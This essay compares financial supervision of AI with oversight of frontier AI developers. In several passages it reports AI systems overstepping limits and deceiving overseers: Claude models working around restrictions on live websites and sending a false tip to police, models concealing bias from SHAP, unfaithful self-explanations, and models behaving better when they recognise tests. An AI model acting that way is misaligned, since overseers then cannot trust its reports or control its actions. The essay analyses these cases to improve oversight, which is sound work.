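In 2024, 46 percent of firms told the Bank of England that they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34 percent that they understood it completely. They attributed the gap largely to systems bought from other companies. Two years later, the regulators asked separately about systems firms had built and systems they had bought. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 77 percent of firms claimed deep knowledge of the systems they had built, but only 24 percent claimed it for those they had bought. To fill the gaps in their knowledge, 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Because the questions changed, these figures don't show whether firms' understanding of their AI has improved.

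Outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the systems that firms rated as highly material, meaning important to their business or finances, up from 35 percent in 2024. Highly material systems fell from 16 to 7 percent of all systems only because firms added so many minor ones. The number of highly material systems rose, so the total must have more than doubled.

Investors in mortgage pools also relied on somebody else's assessment, but the rating agencies published their criteria. A bank that rents a language model (a neural network trained on vast amounts of text) usually can't see the training data or the model's internal numbers, and the supplier can replace the model with a new version. In the 2026 survey, 54 percent of respondents reported difficulty applying model risk management to suppliers' models, more than reported any other governance problem. Although 94 percent of the firms had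 a written policy on AI, only about half monitored their systems continuously or reviewed them at intervals. Similarly, some banks in 2009 had assigned everyone's responsibilities but could not yet produce the figures.

Financial firms depend on a few suppliers for computing and AI models. The three largest suppliers accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported in 2026. In 2024 the top three providers of models had 44 percent of the mentions in their category, up from 18 percent in 2022. Britain has therefore created a regime for "critical third parties", companies outside finance whose failure could disrupt it. The Treasury has designated the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and regulators were due to begin overseeing them in July 2026. The oversight concerns resilience, such as whether a service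 stays available. The regime does much less to address the risk that a working language model gives the same bad advice to many banks.

### What explanation tools measure

In 2024, 81 percent of firms that used AI applied some method of explaining its output. The most popular method, feature importance, ranks a model's inputs by how much they influence its predictions overall. Almost two thirds of firms used SHAP, which divides a single prediction among its inputs. SHAP uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings according to what each player adds to every possible group of the others. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted the rule to models in 2017.

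Suppose a lender's model predicts a 5 percent chance of default for a typical applicant and a 21 percent chance for one with a low credit score and high debts. To explain the extra 16 percentage points, the tool needs the model's predictions from each of those two facts alone. The table shows two models that give this applicant the same chance of default but differ in their predictions from one fact alone.

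| Facts that differ from a typical applicant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Low score only | 9% | 14% |
| High debts only | 7% | 12% |
| Both | 21% | 21% |

In model A, the low score adds 4 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes after the debts. The average is 9, and the same calculation gives 7 for the debts:

Share of the low score = ½ × [(9 − 5) + (21 − 7)] = 9

Share of the high debts = ½ × [(7 − 5) + (21 − 9)] = 7

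Model B gives the same shares, because each fact adds the same amount to its estimate whichever is counted first. But if the applicant paid off the debts, model A's estimate would fall to 9 percent and model B's to 14 percent. A loan officer who had only the explanation would expect 14 percent from both.

Hall pointed out in 2024 that many different models can share the same simplified explanation, and that a single model can have several such explanations. Hall argued that a manager who chooses a complex trading model over a simple one is therefore responsible for any difference between the model's behavior and its explanation.

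SHAP has practical limits too. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations, so for most models the tool must estimate the shares from a sample or take shortcuts. To "remove" an input, it usually fills in values from other people, which can create applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The model's outputs for such applicants may be meaningless, but SHAP still includes them in the average. In 2020 Dylan Slack and co-authors exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They built models that discriminated by race on real cases but switched to a harmless rule on cases detected as the tool's artificial ones, so race often dropped out of the explanation.

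An explanation can also be correct when the model is bad. If a lender had applied SHAP to a default model in 2006, it might have learned, accurately, that the model relied mostly on credit scores, but it would not have learned that the link between scores and defaults was breaking down. Explanation tools are better at catching crude mistakes, such as reliance on an applicant's postcode or on a field that a clerk fills in after the default.

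Language models are even harder to interpret. They can explain their own answers, but the explanations may have little to do with how they produced those answers. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then favoured A on new questions, and their accuracy fell by up to 36 percent. They gave plausible reasons for the wrong answers and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

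The Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) that trains supervisors, published *Managing Explanations* by Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues in 2025. They warned that explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading, while existing rules often assume that a bank can explain its models' results. They suggested that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank controls the risk in other ways. When banks use such models to set their own capital requirements, supervisors could restrict the models to certain kinds of risk or set a floor for the result. The floor seems sensible because it works even if nobody understands the model, much as the multiplier of three did for value at risk.

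### Trading programs that learn to collude

An explanation of one program cannot reveal an effect that arises only when several trade together. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied such an effect in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2024) by simulating a market in which a few programs learn an asset's value each round and decide how much of it to trade. Other investors trade for unrelated reasons, adding random noise, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders. The more aggressively the informed programs trade, the closer the price moves to the true value and the less profit remains for them. Each would earn more if they all held back, as members of a cartel do.

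The programs had no way to send each other messages, and nobody told them to cooperate. Each used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. It keeps a table with an estimated value for every order size in every market situation, and updates one entry after each trade:

New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

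The learning rate α sets the weight given to the latest result, and γ sets the weight given to later profits. The program occasionally tries an order at random, but less often as training goes on.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji measured collusion as a share of the gain that a perfect cartel would make:

Collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

If competition would yield $60 and a cartel $100, programs that earn $90 capture 75 percent of the extra earnings a cartel would bring. Hall reports that in some settings the programs earned almost as much as a full cartel. They did so in two ways, depending on the amount of noise.

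When there was little noise in the market, the programs learned to punish aggressive trading. Suppose two programs each earn $10 a round while both hold back. If one trades aggressively, it earns $15 that round, but the price moves visibly and the other trades aggressively from then on, which leaves both with $6 a round. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, holding back forever is worth 10 ÷ 0.05, or $200, while trading aggressively is worth 15 + 0.95 × 6 ÷ 0.05, or $129, so a program that has tried both will settle on holding back.

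When there is a lot of noise, this threat fails because a jump in the price may come from an unrelated investor. The programs still traded too little because of a flaw in how they learned. For example, a cautious order might always earn $3, while a bold order either earns $15 or loses $5 with equal chances, for an average gain of $5. A program whose first bold orders lose money lowers its estimate of them and switches to cautious ones. It then seldom places another bold order, so its estimate may never be corrected. A program whose first bold orders make money keeps placing them, and further results correct its estimate. Underestimates of bold orders therefore last longer than overestimates, and programs that learn in the same way all make them. Dou, Goldstein and Ji called this collusion through "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the punishing strategy.

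In both cases prices carried less information and the market became less liquid, so other investors paid for the programs' profits. Competition investigators normally look for an agreement or at least some communication, and here they would find neither. An examiner could test for punishment by making one program trade aggressively and watching how the others respond, but this would miss the second mechanism, in which no program retaliates.

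How far this applies to real markets is uncertain. Q-learning is crude compared with current AI and needs a huge number of rounds to learn, during which the rules of the simulated market stay the same. In a real market, a new firm with a bolder program could take the cartel's profits. The experiment does show that a regulator can't assume a market will behave well just because each program in it has harmless instructions.

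### Do language models follow the crowd?

Agents built on language models start with a great deal of prior knowledge, so they may behave differently from programs that learn from nothing. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested whether these agents herd, meaning that they ignore their own information and copy other traders. The paper repeats an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with finance professionals.

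In that experiment an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders act one after another, and each gets a private hint about the asset's value, which is right 70 percent of the time. The price starts at 50 and moves after each trade to the expected value implied by the trades so far. If the first trader buys, the price rises to 70. Suppose the second trader's hint points to 0. It cancels out the first trader's hint, which pointed to 100, so the second trader should value the asset at 50 and sell at 70. Copying the first trader's purchase would be a mistake, because the price already reflects that trader's hint.

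In a trading game where the rational choice is to rely on one's own hint, people often follow the trend, bet against it or don't trade at all. Hansen and Lee found that language models made more rational decisions than the human professionals and relied mainly on their own hints. In other versions of the game, herding is rational because the price adjusts too slowly to what earlier trades reveal. In those versions, the models could be made to herd by explicitly instructing them to maximise profit. They also showed traces of human bias, presumably picked up from their training text.

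*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It uses a classic experiment in which people can work out the true value of the asset they trade, yet still bid it up into a bubble that bursts. Language models mostly priced the asset near its true value and produced only weak bubbles, whether the traders were all copies of one model or several models competed. Their strategies also varied less than people's.

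That last finding matters more for financial stability than the rest. Herding means copying other firms, but firms can also make the same trade at the same time without watching each other, as the stock funds of August 2007 had done when they built up their positions. Suppose each of twenty funds has a 5 percent chance of misreading a piece of news. If their errors are independent, the chance that ten or more misread it is about one in 90 million. If all twenty get the same answer from one model that also has a 5 percent chance of misreading the news, the chance is one in 20. The market is then more fragile, even if the model is more rational than any of the twenty managers it replaced.

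Different instructions can restore some variety among trading agents that share an underlying model. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated stock market with a working order book and gave the agents different strategies, information and wealth. The agents stuck to the strategies they received. But an agent that follows its strategy consistently will also follow a bad one, and firms that compete for the same profits may write similar instructions.

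BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market, built with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, in which language models act as portfolio managers. The researchers will put these managers and rule-based ones through the same conditions. If both groups sell after a shock, the shock explains the sale, but if only the language models sell, the cause is probably the models or their instructions. A project poster with the same title adds tests under stress and trials of measures that might change the agents' behaviour. The BIS listed the work as ongoing in June 2026 and had not published results by early December.

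### Speed and sameness

Jón Daníelsson, who co-wrote the 2001 critique of value at risk, has revived much of that argument with Andreas Uthemann, an economist at the Bank of Canada. In *AI Financial Crises* (2024) and related papers, they start with a firm that must decide in a panic whether to sell at once or wait. For example, selling early might cost a fund $5 million, while waiting would cost nothing if the other funds also wait and $30 million if they sell. The fund should sell as soon as it thinks the chance that the others will sell is above 5 ÷ 30, or about 17 percent.

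Human managers take time to reach that point, and they reach it at different moments. AI systems could reach it much faster, and funds with similar systems and data would reach it together. Daníelsson and Uthemann expect AI to smooth out small fluctuations by buying bargains, but to make the rare crises more violent. A run that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. They want authorities to have their own AI systems, direct links to private firms' systems, and emergency lending that starts automatically when conditions meet a preset trigger. Automatic lending would be fast enough to respond to such a run, but a firm's AI could also learn where the trigger lies and take more risk because a rescue would follow.

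The same worry applies to deposits. If agents manage a tenth of a bank's £50 billion in deposits, and all of them move money when another bank offers a better rate, the bank can lose £5 billion in an afternoon even if there are no rumours about its health. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee raised this possibility in November 2026, and noted that it could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended.

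In his 2024 speech, Hall imagined two trading agents. One, "Val", estimates what assets are worth. If it does so better than people, investors will move their money to it and to similar systems, and human traders will leave the market. Profits per trade will then shrink, and funds will borrow more to keep up their returns, as LTCM did in the 1990s. Neural networks can also be brittle. In a 2014 example, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda led a network to classify it as a gibbon with high confidence. A tiny change in prices might likewise turn a signal from "buy" to "strong sell", and a manager would find it extremely difficult to tell whether the change was an error or an insight.

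Hall's "Flo" is a hypothetical trading agent that predicts what other traders will do. It might learn that it makes most of its money when markets are unstable, and that it can help destabilise them. It could behave well every day until a shock arrives, so a clean record would be weak evidence that it was safe. Hall suggested training agents on the regulators' rule books, then testing whether they had learned to comply or only to avoid getting caught. He stressed that he was describing a possible future and saw nothing of the kind in markets at the time. In November 2026 he warned again that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

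There are reasonable arguments that these fears are exaggerated, and Hall made some of them himself. Agents that use different data, settings and time horizons could form a market as diverse as the human one, and AI might well increase diversity at first. The experiments found less herding among language models than among people. Large firms also have their own reasons for caution, because traders can't fix the cause of a loss they can't explain. As of November 2026, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited.

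The last of these arguments is the strongest for now, though it doesn't show how agents would behave if firms did give them control. The argument from diversity is weaker. Using different models makes identical trades less likely but doesn't rule them out, and the quantitative funds of 2007 also ran their own programs yet still ended up holding some of the same shares.

### Approval by a person, and kill switches

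The Bank of England's position has changed. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, in October 2024 its deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, was asking where AI could make decisions automatically and where there should be a "human in the loop", a person who approves what the system does. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in Portugal on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that the existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does. Phoebe Seers (2026) reported the speech as a shift after years in which officials had insisted that existing frameworks were enough.

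Simple arithmetic supports Breeden. If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each, the checking takes almost 17 hours. A firm can hire more checkers, but it then loses much of what it hoped to save. People who approve thousands of correct actions also stop reading them. The Citigroup trader of 2022 was a human in the loop and overrode hundreds of warnings at once. Approval works better when it is limited to a few large or irreversible actions, although an agent can accidentally avoid it by splitting one large payment into many that each fall below the threshold.

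Breeden also raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. These would go well beyond the switch that each firm must already have for its own algorithms. To stop every agent built on a particular faulty model, an authority would first have to know which orders came from those agents. European and British rules already require firms to record which algorithm made each decision, but firms choose their own labels, so the records may not show that many firms rent the same language model. Otherwise, the authority could only halt trading for everyone, as circuit breakers do now.

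Breeden presented these as research questions that Project Logos is supposed to help answer. The project could also test whether a firm can build public goals, such as market stability, into an agent's objective. In April 2026 Breeden had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In her letter, she pointed to scenario analysis and simulations. Both sides are partly right, because the Bank is actively studying the problem but has not yet adopted a rule specific to trading agents.

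The FCA has relied on rules it already had. In an interview reported in The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said that the main new risk was the speed at which agents act, and that the regulator would apply its existing regime of personal responsibility for senior managers. In November 2026 the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for financial firms, technology companies and social media platforms. Firms that use agents, and their senior managers, keep all their legal obligations, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that a technology company whose agent arranges loans, makes payments or invests for consumers could itself need to follow financial regulation.

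This gives someone at each firm a strong reason to ask questions before switching on an agent. That person may not be able to get answers, because only 24 percent of firms claim deep knowledge of the systems they buy. American supervisors have set no comparable standard, since their April 2026 guidance on models does not cover agents.

In June 2026, nine years after its first warning, the FSB opened a consultation on 12 practices for the responsible adoption of AI, including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident handling. Like the American guidance of 2011, the practices deal with one firm at a time, so they are more useful against failures like Knight Capital's than against many agents making the same trade.

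Some of the hardest questions concern ordinary payments, where AI agents may spread before they reach trading desks. Consumers have so far used agents mainly for recommendations and completed purchases themselves, but technology companies and payment system operators are working to automate the purchase too. If an agent then books the wrong holiday or pays a fraudster, the bank has to establish which system started the payment, whom it represented and what that person had authorised. In November 2026, the Financial Policy Committee listed liability and compensation in such cases as unresolved. Some banks have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

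## Which lessons carry over to the oversight of advanced AI

A bank that uses an AI agent answers to financial supervisors, but the developer of the underlying model usually does not. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly judge their models' risks themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the developer Anthropic, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He also proposed that developers borrow a practice from banking by letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, as supervisors do at some banks.

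In 2023, INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech* made a broader comparison, arguing that executives in both industries rely on opaque models they barely understand, and that their boards and regulators know even less. It recommended independent risk staff inside each company and regulators outside it, with licences and stress tests among the possible tools. The table compares the main parts of US bank supervision with the oversight of American frontier developers in early December 2026.

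| | Large banks | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate of risk | The bank's own models | The developer's own risk report |
| Outside check | Resident examiners with legal powers | Evaluators the developer invites |
| Who can order a stop | The bank or its supervisor | Mainly the developer |
| Cushion for mistakes | Capital and emergency loans from the central bank | Nothing comparable |
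| Record of past losses | Decades of defaults and several crises | A few years of mostly small incidents |
| Comparison across firms | Regular reports in common formats | A pilot study of four companies |

### Developers judge their own models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the models the company had by 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes it as a 186-page report covering three threats: misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend; AI that automates research and development; and chemical or biological weapons.

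Anthropic's argument about misalignment has three layers: its models are unlikely to be good at causing harm in secret, it is very unlikely to have missed a severe and general misalignment, and its safeguards would probably stop most harmful attempts. Suppose each layer has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 cases. If a single flaw can defeat them all, the chance of all three failing may be one in 10. A model that is more capable than its developer thinks could be better at both hiding its aims and getting past a monitor, so the layers may well fail together. Rating agencies wrongly treated separate mortgage pools as independent, and treating these layers as independent would repeat that mistake.

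METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

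Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but did not, and they kept their conclusions. The more serious limitation is that a judgement based on weak capabilities becomes outdated as the models improve. One month later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reported that the capabilities most useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

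An earlier review shows that outsiders can catch flaws in a company's evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's previous risk report, which relied partly on a survey about the company's own use of its model. METR found that the sample was too small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. The miscount was minor, but JPMorgan's internal reviewers had approved a spreadsheet with a much costlier error.

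METR therefore had the skill for effective challenge but not the standing, because it could not make Anthropic change or withhold a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes internal reviews. Since the autumn, the company has required one before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It also prepares safety cases, which are written arguments, supported by evidence, that a model is safe enough. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. If so, its reviewers have more standing than JPMorgan's had, but outsiders have only the company's statement as evidence.

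Developers also set their own limits and can change them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Amodei's defence that the company needed the flexibility and can raise standards across the industry only if it stays at the frontier. This argument has some force, because a company that stops alone may leave the lead to a less careful competitor. But a limit gives little protection if a firm can loosen it under pressure, as JPMorgan did in January 2012 when it raised its value-at-risk limit instead of selling.

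### Who pays, who chooses and who sees the results

The Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will hire auditors before they know what those standards require.

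Companies normally pay the auditors they hire. If AI developers did this, their auditors would have the same conflict of interest as the rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose securities they rated. A regulator could remove this conflict by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers. Congress considered a similar system for credit ratings in 2010 but settled for a study, and the SEC never adopted the system.

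METR avoids part of the conflict. It is funded mostly by donations, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees. It does accept a significant amount of free model use, some of it for its own research and engineering. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that its evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it. Besides METR, it names the consulting firm Accenture and the nonprofit SecureBio as evaluators it works with.

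Evaluators' access has improved quickly. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by October, six METR employees had moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

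This kind of access matters because a model's danger depends on the system around it. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, described the problem to CNBC in September, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Tests of the model alone can show whether it can do something dangerous, but an evaluator may also need its instructions, tools, permissions, safety controls and logs to judge the whole system. Even then, a serious fault may appear only in a combination of conditions that nobody tried. Citigroup left the same kind of gap when it tested each trading system separately.

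The public sees much less than the evaluators do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and it published its main conclusions about risk freely.

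*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a claim by Anthropic. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Its private central estimate was only slightly under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have inferred that the speed-up was well below two. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

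Anthropic has a legitimate reason to keep the redacted details secret, since publishing them might well speed up a race it says it wants to slow. Bank examiners keep their findings confidential too. But an examiner who finds a serious problem can make the bank fix it, while METR can only publish its verdict and hope somebody responds.

The pseudonymous critic Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges points to social ties between the two organisations' staff, which METR discloses, and to the cash value of the free model use. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight.

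METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence, which makes it hard to argue that METR is too friendly to judge the company. The objections that it has too few staff and too little authority are stronger. The SEC's voluntary programme for investment banks also had a small staff and relied on the consent of the firms it watched, although it had legal powers that METR lacks.

Private audits would also make companies hard to compare. After 2007, supervisors learned a great deal by asking many banks the same questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examining the risk that AI agents used inside each company were misaligned. If each of the six companies now hires a different auditor with its own methods, their reports may be as hard to combine as the stock exchanges' records were in 2010.

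### Noticing a fault and stopping it

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

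*Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system at OpenAI that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. In that time, 10,000 agents each taking one action a second could still take 350,000 actions. The delay over the Philadelphia tip, however, lasted two months, about 150,000 times as long. A faster switch would have made no difference there, because the delay came before anyone could have given the order.

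Someone must also be willing to order a stop. Knight Capital's staff knew something was wrong and tried to repair the router while it was still trading. Stopping a frontier model can set a developer back weeks in a race with its competitors, so its engineers will also be tempted to attempt repairs while the model is running. OpenAI accepted such a delay when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access.

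Halting an AI agent also has limits that a trading firm's kill switch does not. Once a trading program stops, its owner still has the unwanted shares but can count them. An AI agent may have started programs on other computers, opened accounts or sent messages, and cutting off its output does not undo any of this. The developer must find these actions in its logs, which is easier if the logs cover everything the agent did and the agent has not learned to avoid being recorded.

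Both companies have therefore turned to prevention. Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models without it. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually search for ways out of the test environment. These measures resemble pre-trade limits and are probably the most direct lesson from automated trading. They work less well after release because customers buy agents to act on the live internet.

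Explaining an incident can take longer than detecting it. According to a critic's list that Mowshowitz reprints, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders resulted from a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. It later retreated from that letter, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. The cause matters because a setting can be corrected quickly, but a tendency to work around restrictions may be present in every copy of the model.

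Authorities would also have to act faster than they do in finance. According to INSEAD Knowledge, large banks must hold enough liquid assets to survive for 30 days, which gives governments time to coordinate, whereas a serious AI crisis would require a response within a day.

### Agents that are safe alone

Developers mostly test AI models one at a time, as banks validated theirs under the American guidance of 2011. The EU's AI Act has a similar focus, presuming that a general-purpose model can pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2026), Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh object that decades of research on finance locate systemic risk in the connections between firms. Under the Act's rule, a huge model that few people use may count as risky while a small one used in thousands of hospitals does not. They would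 also assess what happens when several models fail together, and when institutions build a model into decisions such as lending or policing.

Two studies from November 2026 found that interaction can make AI agents behave worse. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) gave software and consulting tasks to single agents and to teams. The teams could act less safely than single agents, and much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

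Extra agents may not make up for this. Suppose a lone agent catches 90 percent of dangerous errors, while each member of a team of three catches only 50 percent because it expects the others to check. If the three miss errors independently, together they catch 87.5 percent, slightly fewer than the lone agent. If they run on the same model and miss the same errors, they catch only 50 percent.

In the study, naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Britain applies the same idea to people by making one senior manager at each bank answerable for the bank's models. The title alone had an effect in the study, even though an agent cannot lose its job or licence. It is unclear whether naming a lead would still work in long projects with hundreds of agents.

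In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings in which users shared a resource. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. This may be because a separate agent ignores the harm to other users. Suppose ten users share a computer system, and an extra task earns its user $3 but slows the system, which costs each of the ten 50 cents. An agent working for one user runs the task, because its user gains $2.50. If all ten agents do this, each user gains $3 and loses $5. A single agent working for all ten would run none of the tasks. Each separate agent acted in its user's interest, so a test of that agent alone would find no fault.

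A regulator may have to choose between agents that compete for shared resources and agents that all make the same mistake. Putting one agent in charge of everything would solve the first problem but create the second. Frazier (2024), in *Selling Spirals*, recalls a warning by Gary Gensler, then chairman of the SEC, that a future crisis might be traced to a single model or data source that many firms had relied on. The economist Tyler Cowen replied that the number of models would grow and that firms with their own would do better for their clients. Cowen's argument is more convincing for small trading models than for frontier models, which only a few companies can afford to train.

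To make that choice, it would need to know which systems depend on which models. Companies treat this as a commercial secret, much as the stock funds of 2007 treated their positions. Frazier describes a proposal by Andrew Lo, who also studied those funds, for firms to send regulators encrypted data. In a simple method of this type, three firms might run 400, 700 and 900 agents on the same model. The first adds a secret random number, say 5,000, to its count and passes on 5,400. The second adds its own count and passes on 6,100. The third does the same and passes 7,000 back to the first, which subtracts the 5,000 and announces a total of 2,000. No firm has learned another's count. The technique carries over well to AI, but every firm must first count its agents in the same way, and the financial industry needed more than a decade to agree on a format for swaps.

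### Where the comparison breaks down

A quant could write the Gaussian copula on one line and explain each symbol. People can read a neural network only in part, although researchers made progress in the autumn of 2026, when they reported evidence against the standard view that a single neuron, one of the network's basic units, usually mixes unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

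If the result holds for the largest models, inspectors will have an easier starting point than most of them expected, but they will still have to work out how millions of neurons combine to produce a decision. The buyer in Arora and colleagues' model of CDOs could see every loan and still not find the harmful pattern in how the seller had arranged them. The copula is also a warning against expecting too much from readability, because banks went on using it even though its critics inside those banks understood its flaws.

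An AI system may recognise a test and behave better during it. Bank models never posed this problem, because share prices do not change when a bank runs a backtest. Anthropic lists this possibility, called evaluation awareness, among the limitations of its risk assessment. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 percent of real tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks should reveal about ten cases. But if the model recognises 95 percent of the tasks as tests and behaves well on them, only 50 tasks are informative, and there is a 60 percent chance that the testers will see no misbehaviour. Mortgage arrangers also adapted to a known test when they searched for pools that would get good ratings, but in that case people gamed the model, whereas an AI system may itself adapt to the test without anybody having intended it.

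Capital has no close counterpart in AI. It protects a bank's lenders whether a loss comes from a bad model, fraud or a war, so supervisors can rely on it even when they don't understand the risk. An AI developer can set money aside to compensate victims, but this does not contain the harm, and the developer cannot recall a dangerous recipe once people have copied it. The nearest substitute is a safety margin that makes developers stop well before the point of danger, similar to the margin the Basel Committee added when it multiplied banks' risk estimates by three. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is meant to provide such a margin, but METR's doubts about whether the July models had crossed it show that a margin is hard to keep when the measurement is uncertain.

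As lender of last resort, a central bank can often calm a panic by lending against sound assets until buyers return. No authority has a similar remedy if a developer loses control of an AI model, but governments can prepare for that possibility. INSEAD Knowledge suggested requiring large technology companies to build redundancy into critical infrastructure, so that hospitals or payment systems could keep running while an AI system is shut down.

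AI developers have even less data on past losses than bank modellers had. If a developer has run a model for 1,000 days without a catastrophe, that record only rules out a daily risk above about 0.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. A daily risk of 0.3 percent would mean a two-in-three chance of catastrophe within a year. The calculation assumes that the model and its uses stay the same, but developers replace their models every few months. Small incidents provide more data, but they predict disasters only if the two have the same causes.

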